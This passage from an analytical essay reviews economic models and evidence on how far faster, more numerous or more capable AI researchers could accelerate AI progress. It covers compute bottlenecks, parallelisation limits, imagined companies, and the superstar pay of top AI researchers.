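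Fast thinking can also improve judgement, because a researcher can use the waiting time to plan the next experiment more carefully. *TasteVal* (2026) reports a test of this with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5.0. It measures research taste as a "compute multiplier", which is how much more good choices get out of the computing power available for experiments. The model ran at three levels of reasoning effort, and in a fourth setting it had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced a large amount of text or the current experiment had finished. The multiplier rose with the amount of thinking, so 1.67 may be too low a limit for a fast thinker who uses the wait well.

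Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario relies on the value of judgement. In a passage quoted in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, they imagine an AI system that chooses experiments far better than people do but is worse at carrying them out. They argue that even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, better choices alone could more than double the pace of progress. The post objects that AI research also involves collecting data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, and that well-chosen experiments can't make up for delays in all of these. It adds that AI systems will probably learn to choose experiments well only after they have learned to carry them out.

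The post's author accepted in the comments that the objection was based mainly on a misunderstanding. The forecast's "superhuman AI researcher" has to be good at nearly everything AI researchers do, so few tasks would still be done at human speed. The objection still applies to systems that can do only some of the work.

### Jones's model of bottlenecks

Jones models more generally what happens when AI does only part of the work. He divides research into many tasks, each done by people or machines, and asks how a laboratory with a fixed budget can make the most progress. Progress depends on an average of the tasks' outputs, the same kind of average that Ahmadpoor and Jones used for the members of a team. Jones uses θ in place of their ρ, and a lower θ means stronger bottlenecks. When θ is below 0, a task with no output stops all progress. At θ = −1 the average is the harmonic mean, which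 also underlies Amdahl's law.

Now suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that currently take a share *c* of the budget. For θ below 0, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 − *c*)^((1 − θ)/θ)

which is 1/(1 − *c*)² when θ = −1. For a third of the budget, that gives 2.25. Amdahl's law would give only 1.5, but in Jones's model the laboratory also spends the money it has saved on the remaining tasks, which supplies another factor of 1.5.

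American and other national statistics suggest that about two thirds of research spending goes on people. Jones assigns the remaining third to "machine tasks", which cover everything from computers to microscopes. With θ = −1, the formula gives these limits.

| Tasks at which AI is infinitely productive | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 1.44 |
| All machine tasks | 2.25 |
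| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | 9 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 225 |

The speed-up depends far more on the range of tasks AI can do than on how well it does a few of them. Under these assumptions, AI has to take over about half of the human tasks before a tenfold speed-up becomes possible, however well it performs. But even the smallest speed-up in the table would matter if it lasted. Jones calculates that raising annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, about 1.44 times as fast, would make living standards roughly 50 times as high after 150 years. At the old rate, they would be about 15 times as high.

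Jones also uses the model to answer a question from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence", or "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" In Jones's model, the return to a small improvement in machines equals the share of research spending that goes on the tasks they perform. If that share is a third, making the machines 1% more productive speeds up progress by about 0.33%. The return shrinks as the machines improve, because their tasks take up a smaller share of the budget.

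A superhuman researcher would take over the human tasks but still need ordinary equipment, a case that none of the rows in the table quite describes. If the human tasks account for two thirds of spending, the same formula gives a limit of 9. That figure assumes that money saved on salaries can speed up the rest of the work, for example by buying a second microscope. More money can't make a cell culture grow three times as fast, though, and if it can't speed up any of the remaining tasks, the limit falls to 3.

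But good judgement also makes the equipment more productive. If each experiment were three times as informative, the limit of 9 would rise to 27, just as better choices raised the limit from 1.67 to 5 in the 100-week programme.

All of these results depend heavily on θ. Jones takes the value of −1 partly from Ahmadpoor and Jones, who found that θ was below 0 in all of the hundreds of scientific and technical fields they analysed, and about −1 in the median field. But those estimates come from differences between coauthors, and tasks within a project may combine differently. Jones also notes that his computer can do in a minute a calculation for a large statistical study that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is a good reason to expect little from a tool that does one task extremely well, but it is weaker evidence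 about a researcher who also decides what to calculate.

The factors in the table also describe only the initial effect. In areas such as computer chips, each improvement has been harder to find than the last, and a faster researcher reaches the hard problems sooner. Jones expects the effect on growth rates in such areas to weaken over time.

Some improvements also have a fixed ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, even a perfect programmer can at most double its efficiency.

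### Can researchers replace computing power?

In AI research, most of the waiting is for computers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers' thinking can replace computing power. At σ = 0, more thinking is no use without more computing power, just as another taxi driver is no use without another taxi. If σ is 1 or more, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of computers. Between 0 and 1, more thinking helps, but the shortage of computers eventually limits the speed-up.

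In the usual formula, σ corresponds to Jones's θ, with θ = 1 − 1/σ. Suppose a company has unlimited brilliant researchers but no more computers than before, and that thinking and computing power start with equal weight. The largest possible speed-up is then 2 times if σ = 0.5, about 6 times if σ = 0.71, and about 30 times if σ = 0.83. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works out the last of these cases. At σ = 1 there is no limit. The maximum speed-up is therefore very sensitive to small errors in σ.

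Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If employees and computing power can easily replace each other, companies should have bought much more computing power per employee. They did, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that thinking can replace computing power very well.

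They then tried a second version, based on the objection that researchers are limited by how many experiments they can run on models near the frontier, rather than by total computing power. Some ideas need testing on models close in size to the company's largest, and those models keep growing. If a company has ten times as many computers but its largest model also takes ten times as much computing power to train, it can run no more of these near-frontier experiments than before. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value in the drivers and taxis example.

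In both versions, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, but the versions disagree about why because they use different prices. The first uses the price of a unit of computing power, which was falling, so the companies seem to have been switching to computing as it got cheaper. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which was rising even relative to wages, so the companies were paying more for something they apparently could not replace.

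There is a good argument for the second version. These companies' computing power has grown much faster than their staff. If raw computing power and researchers were strong complements, meaning that σ was well below 1, the companies should by now have more computing power than their researchers could use. Yet they keep buying more, which makes sense either if σ is high or if they need the new computers just to keep running the same number of near-frontier experiments.

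However, the estimate for that version rests on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct annual figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption determines the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The ratio is hard to establish. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs, although this estimate and the one-third figure may use different definitions of research.

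The first estimate isn't secure either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the value at which the limit disappears, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

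A superhuman researcher might also need fewer near-frontier experiments. If researchers can reliably predict how a method will work in a large model from tests a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would take. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as fixed. A researcher much better at it than people are would raise the limit on the speed-up, even if σ for near-frontier experiments were close to 0.

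The limit is also unlikely to lie just above the ability of today's staff. If a company had OpenAI's computers, but its employees all thought ten times as slowly and its best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median one, it would presumably make much slower progress. If better and faster researchers help up to OpenAI's present level, they probably help somewhat beyond it, although the benefit may shrink.

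Computing power may not be the main limit for a weak researcher. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents repeated research on eight topics with much faster chips. Their papers' average score from an automated reviewer did not improve, going from 4.51 to 4.26. The study concludes that poor experiment design held the agents back. Better researchers would be limited by computing power sooner, because they would have more experiments worth running.

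### What AI researchers expect

The people who run these experiments have also given estimates. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked the researchers to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much thinking, while its computing power for experiments kept growing at the usual rate.

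The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed that they were very unsure. If thinking and computing power have equal weight, and the 900-fold increase in thinking counts in full, this range corresponds to a σ between about 0.5 and 0.93. So even the highest guess implies that limited computing power would hold progress back somewhat.

Most of the five said the main obstacle was the time that experiments take to run, and one said that their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computers. They disagreed more about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One thought that many people already choose well and that noisy results limit how much anyone can learn from past experiments. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that the AI workforce might run more of the valuable ones. A third saw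 a large gain in avoiding experiments that work as intended but answer a misguided question.

Opinions also differed on whether small experiments could replace large ones. Small experiments mostly require researchers' time to write code, so fast AI workers could run many more of them. But some techniques work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2.

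Five people are a very small sample. Forethought found them through its own contacts and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The copies in the scenario have no better judgement than the employees they replace, so the range of 2 to 20 reflects their speed and number. A workforce with superhuman judgement might exceed that range.

### Do surroundings limit intelligence?

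François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that a brain is only one part of what lets a person solve problems, and that much of the rest lies in language, tools, education and institutions. A potential genius born in 10,000 BC would never have learned to read and could not have done modern science. Chollet also pointed out that most people with exceptionally high IQs achieve nothing exceptional, and that science has advanced at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown enormously. He concluded that a single superhuman mind would not suddenly transform research, because its surroundings would limit what it could do.

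The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the same year that surroundings can't explain everything, since a chimpanzee in a human environment doesn't learn to do science. A more capable mind can make better use of the same libraries and laboratories.

Chollet's example shows that a mind needs a rich environment, but an AI system that has learned from most of what people have written already has much of that environment. His argument about institutions is stronger. A superb researcher still needs people to grant access to equipment, fund projects and act on the results. Olympiad participants from low-income countries published a third less than equally high scorers from rich ones, which suggests that such things matter a good deal. The steady pace of science is harder to interpret, because it could come from slow institutions or from problems getting harder.

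### Problems with nothing to infer

Intelligence can replace experiments only if past results contain clues about future ones. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, the economist Cunningham describes research as a search across a landscape where the height of each point is unknown until someone tests that point, and distinguishes three kinds of landscape.

In a random landscape, testing one point gives no information about the others. If one of 1,000 untested substances works and there is no clue to which, even a genius will need about 500 tests on average, because the only way to save tests is to avoid repeating them. Cunningham's examples of such problems include discovering new species and reading the letters of a genome.

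A rugged landscape has a pattern only over short distances, so each result helps predict nearby points but not distant ones. A fairly simple calculation gives the best prediction, so greater intelligence again adds little.

In a regular landscape, a hidden structure connects distant points. Someone who works it out can use results from one place to predict those in another, as AI systems now do with the shapes of proteins. If the structure rules out 900 of the 1,000 substances, the average search falls from about 500 tests to about 50. Cunningham expects AI to help most with problems of this kind.

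It is often hard to know in advance which kind of landscape a field has. Results that have looked random to everyone so far may follow a pattern that only a better researcher could see. A superhuman researcher might therefore be useful in fields where the best human scientists have had to rely on trial and error, but only if there is a pattern to find.

### Mathematics, machine learning and drug development

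Fields differ greatly in how much of their work is waiting. This table uses invented shares to show how much the difference matters. The last column assumes the researcher also has good enough judgement to cut the waiting to a third.

| Field | Assumed share of time spent waiting | Speed-up from instant thinking | With better judgement as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5% | 20 | 60 |
| Machine learning | 60% | 1.67 | 5 |
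| Drug development | 90% | 1.11 | 3.3 |

Where experiments are slow, most of the speed-up has to come from better judgement.

Jones thinks superintelligence could enormously speed up progress in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking. A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* likewise expected a vast number of copies of the 1,000 best mathematicians, running 1,000 times as fast, to speed up mathematics more than 1,000-fold. Mathematicians wait for colleagues to check their proofs, but a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language, which leaves the difficulty of the problems as the main limit.

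Machine learning, the branch of computer science behind modern AI, lies between the other two fields. Researchers can shorten many of the waits by buying more computers or testing ideas on smaller models, while biologists have no similar way to speed up a slow-growing cell culture. But past progress may make thinking alone look more effective than it is. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together, so some of the progress credited to better algorithms may have depended on having more computers.

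In drug development, a better researcher could help a great deal with finding promising molecules, a problem Cunningham counts among the regular landscapes. But the trials that follow take as long as the disease and the treatment require. Suppose a company has ten candidate drugs, only one of which works, and each needs a two-year trial. If it tests them one at a time, it will take 11 years on average to find the right one, while a perfect researcher would pick it first and need two. If the company can afford to test all ten at once, it will also have its answer in two years, and the perfect researcher will save it the cost of nine trials but no time.

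## Can many copies or faster thinking replace a better researcher?

A company that can test ten candidate drugs at once will find the one that works as soon as a perfect researcher would, so numbers can sometimes make up for poor judgement. AI companies may soon be able to add researchers by running many copies of a model. Eth and Davidson (2025) explain in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that training an AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. They estimated that the computers needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.

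If each copy were as good as a top human researcher, the company would have the equivalent of millions of them. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems may need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect that time to fall quickly. Even so, they guess that with a workforce many times larger than today's, the efficiency of AI software would double only every month or two. They thought it was doubling about every six months, so progress would be 3 to 6 times as fast.

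### Why each extra researcher adds less

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) starts from the difference between duplicating a car factory, which can double the number of cars made, and duplicating a research paper, which adds almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

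One obstacle is duplication. In *Simultaneous Innovation and Economic Growth* (Gabrovski, 2017), firms choose research projects without coordinating, so several may make the same innovation while nobody attempts others. Suppose a field has 100 equally good projects, each of which one person can complete, and every researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers will complete 9.6 different projects on average, and twenty will complete 18, nearly twice as many. But 100 researchers will complete 63, and 200 will complete only 87. If they coordinated well, 100 researchers would complete all 100 projects, but another 100 would have nothing to do unless somebody found new projects.

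Coordination takes time, too. A group of 10 people contains 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a group of 100 contains 4,950.

Some work also has to happen in order. Trammell imagines a team trying to double a robot factory's productivity. The team won't do it in ten minutes no matter how many of today's engineers join, because it needs several rounds of finding possible improvements, making them and testing the result.

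Forecasters summarise these losses with the parallelisation exponent, λ. If *N* researchers work at once, they count as *N* to the power λ.

| λ | 100 researchers count as | Researchers needed to count as 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 4 | about 2,150 |

Faster thinking avoids most of these losses. If everyone in a programme and all their experiments were ten times as fast, each year would contain ten years of ordinary research, with every step still building on the last. In practice, the thinking speeds up that much but the experiments speed up less. In the scenario in Forethought's interviews, 30 copies of each employee think 30 times as fast, supplying 900 times as much thinking. At λ = 0.5, the 30 copies count as only about 5.5 but the speedup counts in full, so together they count as about 164 times as much thinking.

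### Where the exponents come from

Economists usually combine the exponent with a second number, β, for how quickly new ideas get harder to find:

growth rate of technology ∝ *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *S* is the number of researchers and *A* is the level of technology. If technology grows at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of *S* must equal β times the growth rate of *A*.

This makes λ very hard to measure from history. Suppose the number of researchers grew by 4% a year while technology improved by 1% a year. Those figures fit λ = 1 with β = 4 and λ = 0.5 with β = 2 equally well. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose a hundredfold, progress would immediately become 100 times as fast in the first case and 10 times as fast in the second.

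*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of λ = 0.75 with data in which research effort grew by about 4% a year between 1930 and 2015, but we can't determine from such data whether 0.75 is right. The paper also suggests that a growing workforce might do the most easily divided work first, in which case the exponent would fall as more researchers arrive. Cunningham and colleagues don't assume a constant exponent either.

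Forecasters have better estimates of a related quantity, how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. The central estimates collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) run from about 0.8 to 4. But this quantity mixes λ with β, so we can't use it to work out how much 100 copies would contribute. Forecasters also assume that each doubling of effort brings the same number of doublings in efficiency, and the support for this is weak. Eth and Davidson defend it partly by analogy with solar panels, whose cost has fallen steadily as total production has grown, and admit that most of their evidence is "speculative or indirect". The exponents in forecasts are therefore closer to informed guesses than to measurements.

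### Is there a limit to how many researchers can help?

The formula implies that, with any constant exponent above zero, enough researchers can produce any speed of progress. At λ = 0.3, for example, ten billion times as many researchers would make progress 1,000 times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible, since no number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. He argues that only a finite number of researchers can be useful at any moment, and that this number depends on "parallelization technology", the tools and methods for dividing up research and recombining it. An accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once.

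Trammell expects two main obstacles in AI research. First, training runs and experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. Faster chips can shorten these sequences, but more computers can't. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. AI systems may do this much better than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know and share code and records at once. Trammell therefore thinks the move from human to AI researchers could bring a large, one-time rise in how many can usefully work together. After that, the number would rise only as fast as the methods improved.

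He asks what this would mean for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, and progress keeps accelerating. In the usual models, this happens if software has historically improved faster than research effort has grown. If it has, there are three cases.

| How fast the usable number of researchers grows | What happens |
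|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of AI researchers | The explosion happens as in the usual models |
| More slowly than the supply, but faster than technology improves | The explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may become faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

The argument that a limit exists is convincing, but it doesn't establish whether AI research could use ten thousand researchers at once or ten billion. Trammell acknowledges that the question "has barely been studied" and proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This would show how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's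 way, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. The history of improvements to NanoGPT could also help. If people could have found most of them in any order, many agents could have looked for them at once, whereas improvements that depend on earlier ones would have taken just as long however many agents worked on them.

Another problem is that identical copies share biases. Trammell argues that even if every copy of an AI model were as smart as Einstein, a hundred of them might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Bohr argued with Einstein about the theory for decades, and a second Einstein would probably have had the same objections as the first. Trammell thinks shared biases severely limit today's systems but that this may not last, because AI models are much easier to change than brains. AI teams could eventually become more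 diverse than human ones.

### Three imagined companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), by Greenblatt with help from Lifland, estimates how much better an AI company would do with more, faster and more capable researchers by considering how much worse it would do with fewer, slower and less capable ones. The post compares three imagined companies with the same total computing power, measured in H100s, a type of AI chip.

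| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | The median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has expanded rapidly | Like the world's 100 best |
| Number of H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

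AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one year in which AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. The 50-fold speedup includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. They argue that if NormalCorp makes progress at least 10 times as fast as SlowCorp, AutomatedCorp should have at least as large an advantage over NormalCorp. Their best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to do much worse than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to do only a little better, has to explain why returns drop off just above the ability and speed of present-day staff.

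Greenblatt and Lifland give several reasons why the two steps might differ:

- **Numbers.** Extra researchers add less as a company grows. To allow for this, AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp, while NormalCorp has only 5 times as many as SlowCorp. This amounts to assuming an exponent of 0.7 for the smaller step and 0.3 for the larger one, which makes both worth a factor of about 3.
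- **Short deadlines.** People need time to start a project, so a week may be worth less than a fiftieth of a year. The post suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks instead.
- **Balance.** A farm with 100 times less water grows much less wheat, but one with 100 times more water may hardly benefit. AI companies may similarly have about the right balance of researchers and computers. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because the computing power available for AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold in 12 years without an obvious drop in its usefulness.
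- **The best researchers.** SlowCorp loses everyone above the median, while AutomatedCorp mostly gains more people like NormalCorp's best.

In reply to the point about balance, a commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argued that the number of experiments run at close to the scale of the largest models had not grown in the same way, so it could still be a bottleneck.

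For the value of copies, the most important difference is that SlowCorp loses its best people while AutomatedCorp gains many more excellent ones. Suppose losing its best people makes SlowCorp 2.5 times slower and its other disadvantages make it 4 times slower, for a total factor of 10. If a company needs only a few excellent people to choose its direction, AutomatedCorp gains little by having 200,000 of them, and its matching speed-up would be 4 instead of 10. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest a more even comparison, in which every SlowCorp researcher is worse than a NormalCorp counterpart by the gap between the median and the best, and every AutomatedCorp researcher is better by the same amount. AutomatedCorp would then have superhuman researchers, which it lacks in the original version.

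The guess of 20 also already allows for large losses. Thinking 50 times as fast with the equivalent of 3.2 times as many staff would give a factor of about 160, even before counting the staff's higher quality. The comparison is useful for checking whether someone's guesses are consistent, but its result still depends on a guess about SlowCorp, which nobody has observed.

### Turning quality into numbers

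The standard growth formula doesn't distinguish between better researchers and more of them. Tadepalli uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, to illustrate the problem. If researchers differed only in how much they contribute to a total, enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

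Tom Davidson nevertheless uses such a formula to forecast how quickly AI could improve itself. He accepts that perhaps no number of average people could match a genius, so he asks instead how many average researchers would match someone slightly above average. In his example, one standard deviation of ability has the same effect as tripling the number of researchers, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast (an exponent of about 0.37). About one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the average.

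He then repeats the step for each further standard deviation.

| Standard deviations above average | Equivalent number of researchers | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times as many | 1.5 times as fast |
| 2 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 81 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 729 | 11.4 |

Davidson admits that this involves two unrealistic assumptions. The model converts better judgement into extra copies, though copies can't replace judgement, and it assumes that adding copies helps without limit, though in reality it wouldn't. But he thinks the two errors may roughly cancel out. Most of the "copies" in his forecast stand for greater ability, so the forecast depends only on the gains from greater ability continuing. If each standard deviation of ability does make progress 1.5 times as fast, the last column is right even if 729 average researchers could never do what one exceptional researcher does.

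This is a reasonable defence as long as the extra researchers are only a unit of measurement. It fails when a company runs more copies of the same system, because the copies may duplicate work or share blind spots. The defence also depends on the size of each step, which is very uncertain. Davidson's main assumptions imply that a model trained with ten times as much effective computing power would make research progress 4 times as fast. When he recalculated the figure partly from a survey of AI researchers, he got 2.2 times.

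Someone also objected to Davidson that the steps might get larger above the human range. An AI system more intelligent than anyone before it might find many ideas that are easy for it but still undiscovered because they are nearly impossible for everyone else. Davidson agreed that this was a reason to expect larger gains, and suggested looking for the same effect among humans. If the best researcher in a field has this kind of advantage, the gap between the best and the tenth-best should matter more than their difference in ability would suggest. He guessed that this comparison would raise his estimates.

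Tadepalli instead distinguishes between AI becoming able to do more of the tasks in AI research and AI doing more work per unit of computing power on tasks it already handles. Neither kind of improvement can replace the other for long. If AI labour becomes extremely plentiful but can't do some of the tasks, people have to do them, and their speed limits progress. If AI can do more tasks but no more work in total, the same computing power has to cover all of them.

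Using data on recent AI progress, Tadepalli estimates that a shortage of AI labour is more likely to prevent an explosion than a shortage of tasks it can do. Labour was the tighter limit in 80% of simulations. This is some evidence that copies matter, but the estimates are very uncertain, and Tadepalli measures ability by the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. The model also treats doing a task better as equivalent to doing it more cheaply, so it can't be used to estimate how much a company would gain from a researcher who thinks of something nobody else would.

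### Apples within reach

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research to picking apples with the help of a robot, and its central idea is how high a picker can reach. The robot picks quickly and cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree. A second identical robot clears the low branches sooner but leaves the same apples at the top.

If *h* is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share still on the tree is

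*h* × *e*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − *h*) × *e*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

where *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the amounts spent on people and AI agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are how quickly each finds unpicked apples. Agents appear only in the first term because they can't reach the apples in the second.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and, for the same money, find them ten times as quickly as people do. The table shows the share each group would pick alone, with *r*ₐ = 1 and *r*ₕ = 0.1.

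| Amount spent | Agents pick | People pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 10% |
| 2 | 52% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 33% |
| 8 | 60% | 55% |
| 16 | 60% | 80% |

Agents are far ahead at first, but people overtake them at about 9 units of spending. The cheapest plan is to spend on agents until their returns fall to match people's, then spend the rest on people. A better AI model raises *h*, which gives agents new apples to pick and so another burst of progress. This resembles the earlier example of a proof that only people above some threshold can find, except that here the ideas have many different thresholds.

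The model also gives a condition for AI systems to keep improving themselves without people. If each harvest makes the next robot taller, progress can continue only if enough apples lie just above the current robot's reach. If clearing the low branches adds very little height, the next robot will be unable to reach more apples.

Cunningham and Shetty offer several kinds of evidence, all from before mid-2026:

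- The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they improved training time by about 11%. Karpathy had missed them himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking.
- In a public competition to train a GPT-2-level model as quickly as possible, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Two improvements by AI systems saved about 1% each, whereas Muon, a new training method that people invented, saved 21%.
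- On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents improved quickly and then levelled off while people kept going.
- The mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had helped solve about 50 of the open problems posed by Paul Erdős, with about 600 remaining. He expected a few more to fall when the models next improved.

RE-Bench fits the predicted curves most directly. The training competition is weaker evidence, because Muon arrived when there was much more training time left to cut. People also saved 30% by importing an existing tool and 8% by upgrading their software, so a large saving doesn't necessarily require a deep idea. None of these examples fully tests the claim that more copies of the same agent would add little. The agents may have levelled off because they lost track of a long project. If so, fresh copies could have continued it.

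Cunningham and Shetty are also unsure how far the agents of March 2026 could get before they stopped, estimating about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. Their model leaves out human discoveries that create new work for agents. It also assumes that all copies have the same reach, though copies with different training might reach different branches.

Trammell's proposed experiment could help answer this question if it also varied how long the agents worked. Researchers could compare 100 agents working for one day with one agent working for 100 days. If the single agent got much further, the main problem would be that the work is hard to divide. If both stopped at the same point, they would have run out of ideas within their reach, and the remedy would be a better researcher.

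### When copies, speed or judgement matters most

Copies help most when the work divides into many independent pieces and the results are quick to check. For example, each of Karpathy's 700 changes took about five minutes to test, so several agents could have split the work and finished sooner, even if none of them had better ideas.

Faster thinking helps most when the work is mainly thinking and each step depends on the last. A mathematician who thinks ten times as fast can finish a long proof in about a tenth of the time, while ten mathematicians of ordinary speed may all have to wait for the same intermediate result. But speed, like extra copies, is of limited help when nobody involved can think of the central idea.

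Better judgement matters most when experiments are scarce or the remaining ideas are too hard for weaker researchers to find. A thousand copies of a researcher must still share the same computers, but a researcher with better judgement learns more from each experiment. *TasteVal* treats this as a way for AI to speed up research that is separate from supplying more labour. It estimates that the progress AI systems make with the same experimental computing power doubles with every 4.6-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability.

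A company with one superhuman AI researcher could probably run many copies of it. The first copy would bring new ideas within reach and could choose better experiments for everyone. If λ is 0.5, running 99 more would make the work at most ten times as fast. The extra copies would not find ideas beyond the first copy's reach unless they differed from it, but they could work on the easier new ideas. Less capable AI systems could help with those once the first copy had shown where to look.

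## How much do the best people matter in AI research, and what do forecasts assume?

AI companies already pay their best researchers as if a few people made an enormous difference. According to *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, a superstar at a leading company earns over $30 million a year, while most of their colleagues earn around $1 million and a university postdoc earns around $50,000. Epoch AI presents these as ballpark figures, and took ordinary company researchers' pay from a salary-data website and superstars' pay from news reports. Meta allegedly offered some OpenAI researchers packages worth $100 million.

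These pay gaps are far larger than the measured gaps in research output. Among physicists with long careers, the top person in 10,000 had about 25 times as many career citations as the median, while the AI superstar earns about 600 times as much as the postdoc. Pay can differ enormously between people of nearly equal ability, so the pay gaps may not mean that a few researchers account for a very large part of AI progress, as they would if companies paid people in proportion to what they contributed.

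### Why a small edge can earn a fortune

The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It requires that one person's work reach a large market and that more work of slightly lower quality be a poor substitute. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds and got most of the attention, and no number of slower sprinters could have taken his place. American pay statistics fit the first condition. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, because a film can reach any number of viewers. For truck drivers, who serve one customer at a time, the ratio is 1.4.

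Epoch AI argues that AI research meets both conditions. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, and the same few models serve all of them, so a single improvement reaches every user. If a company expects to earn $20 billion from a model, a researcher whose choices make the model 0.5% more valuable is worth $100 million to the company, even if the next-best candidate is almost as good.

According to Epoch AI, the second condition holds because companies have too little computing power to test every idea. It imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at once. A superstar gets insights from three of them and a "merely very good" researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they find the same two insights.

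Whether more researchers could make up for the difference depends on what the superstar does better. If the superstar chooses better experiments, adding a second very good researcher doesn't help, because the two share the same ten places and still get two insights. If the superstar is better at interpreting results, a second opinion could help a lot. If two very good researchers each have an independent 20% chance of seeing what an experiment shows, together they would get 3.6 insights on average, more than the superstar's three. So the argument is strongest for research taste in choosing experiments, or where researchers have the same blind spots.

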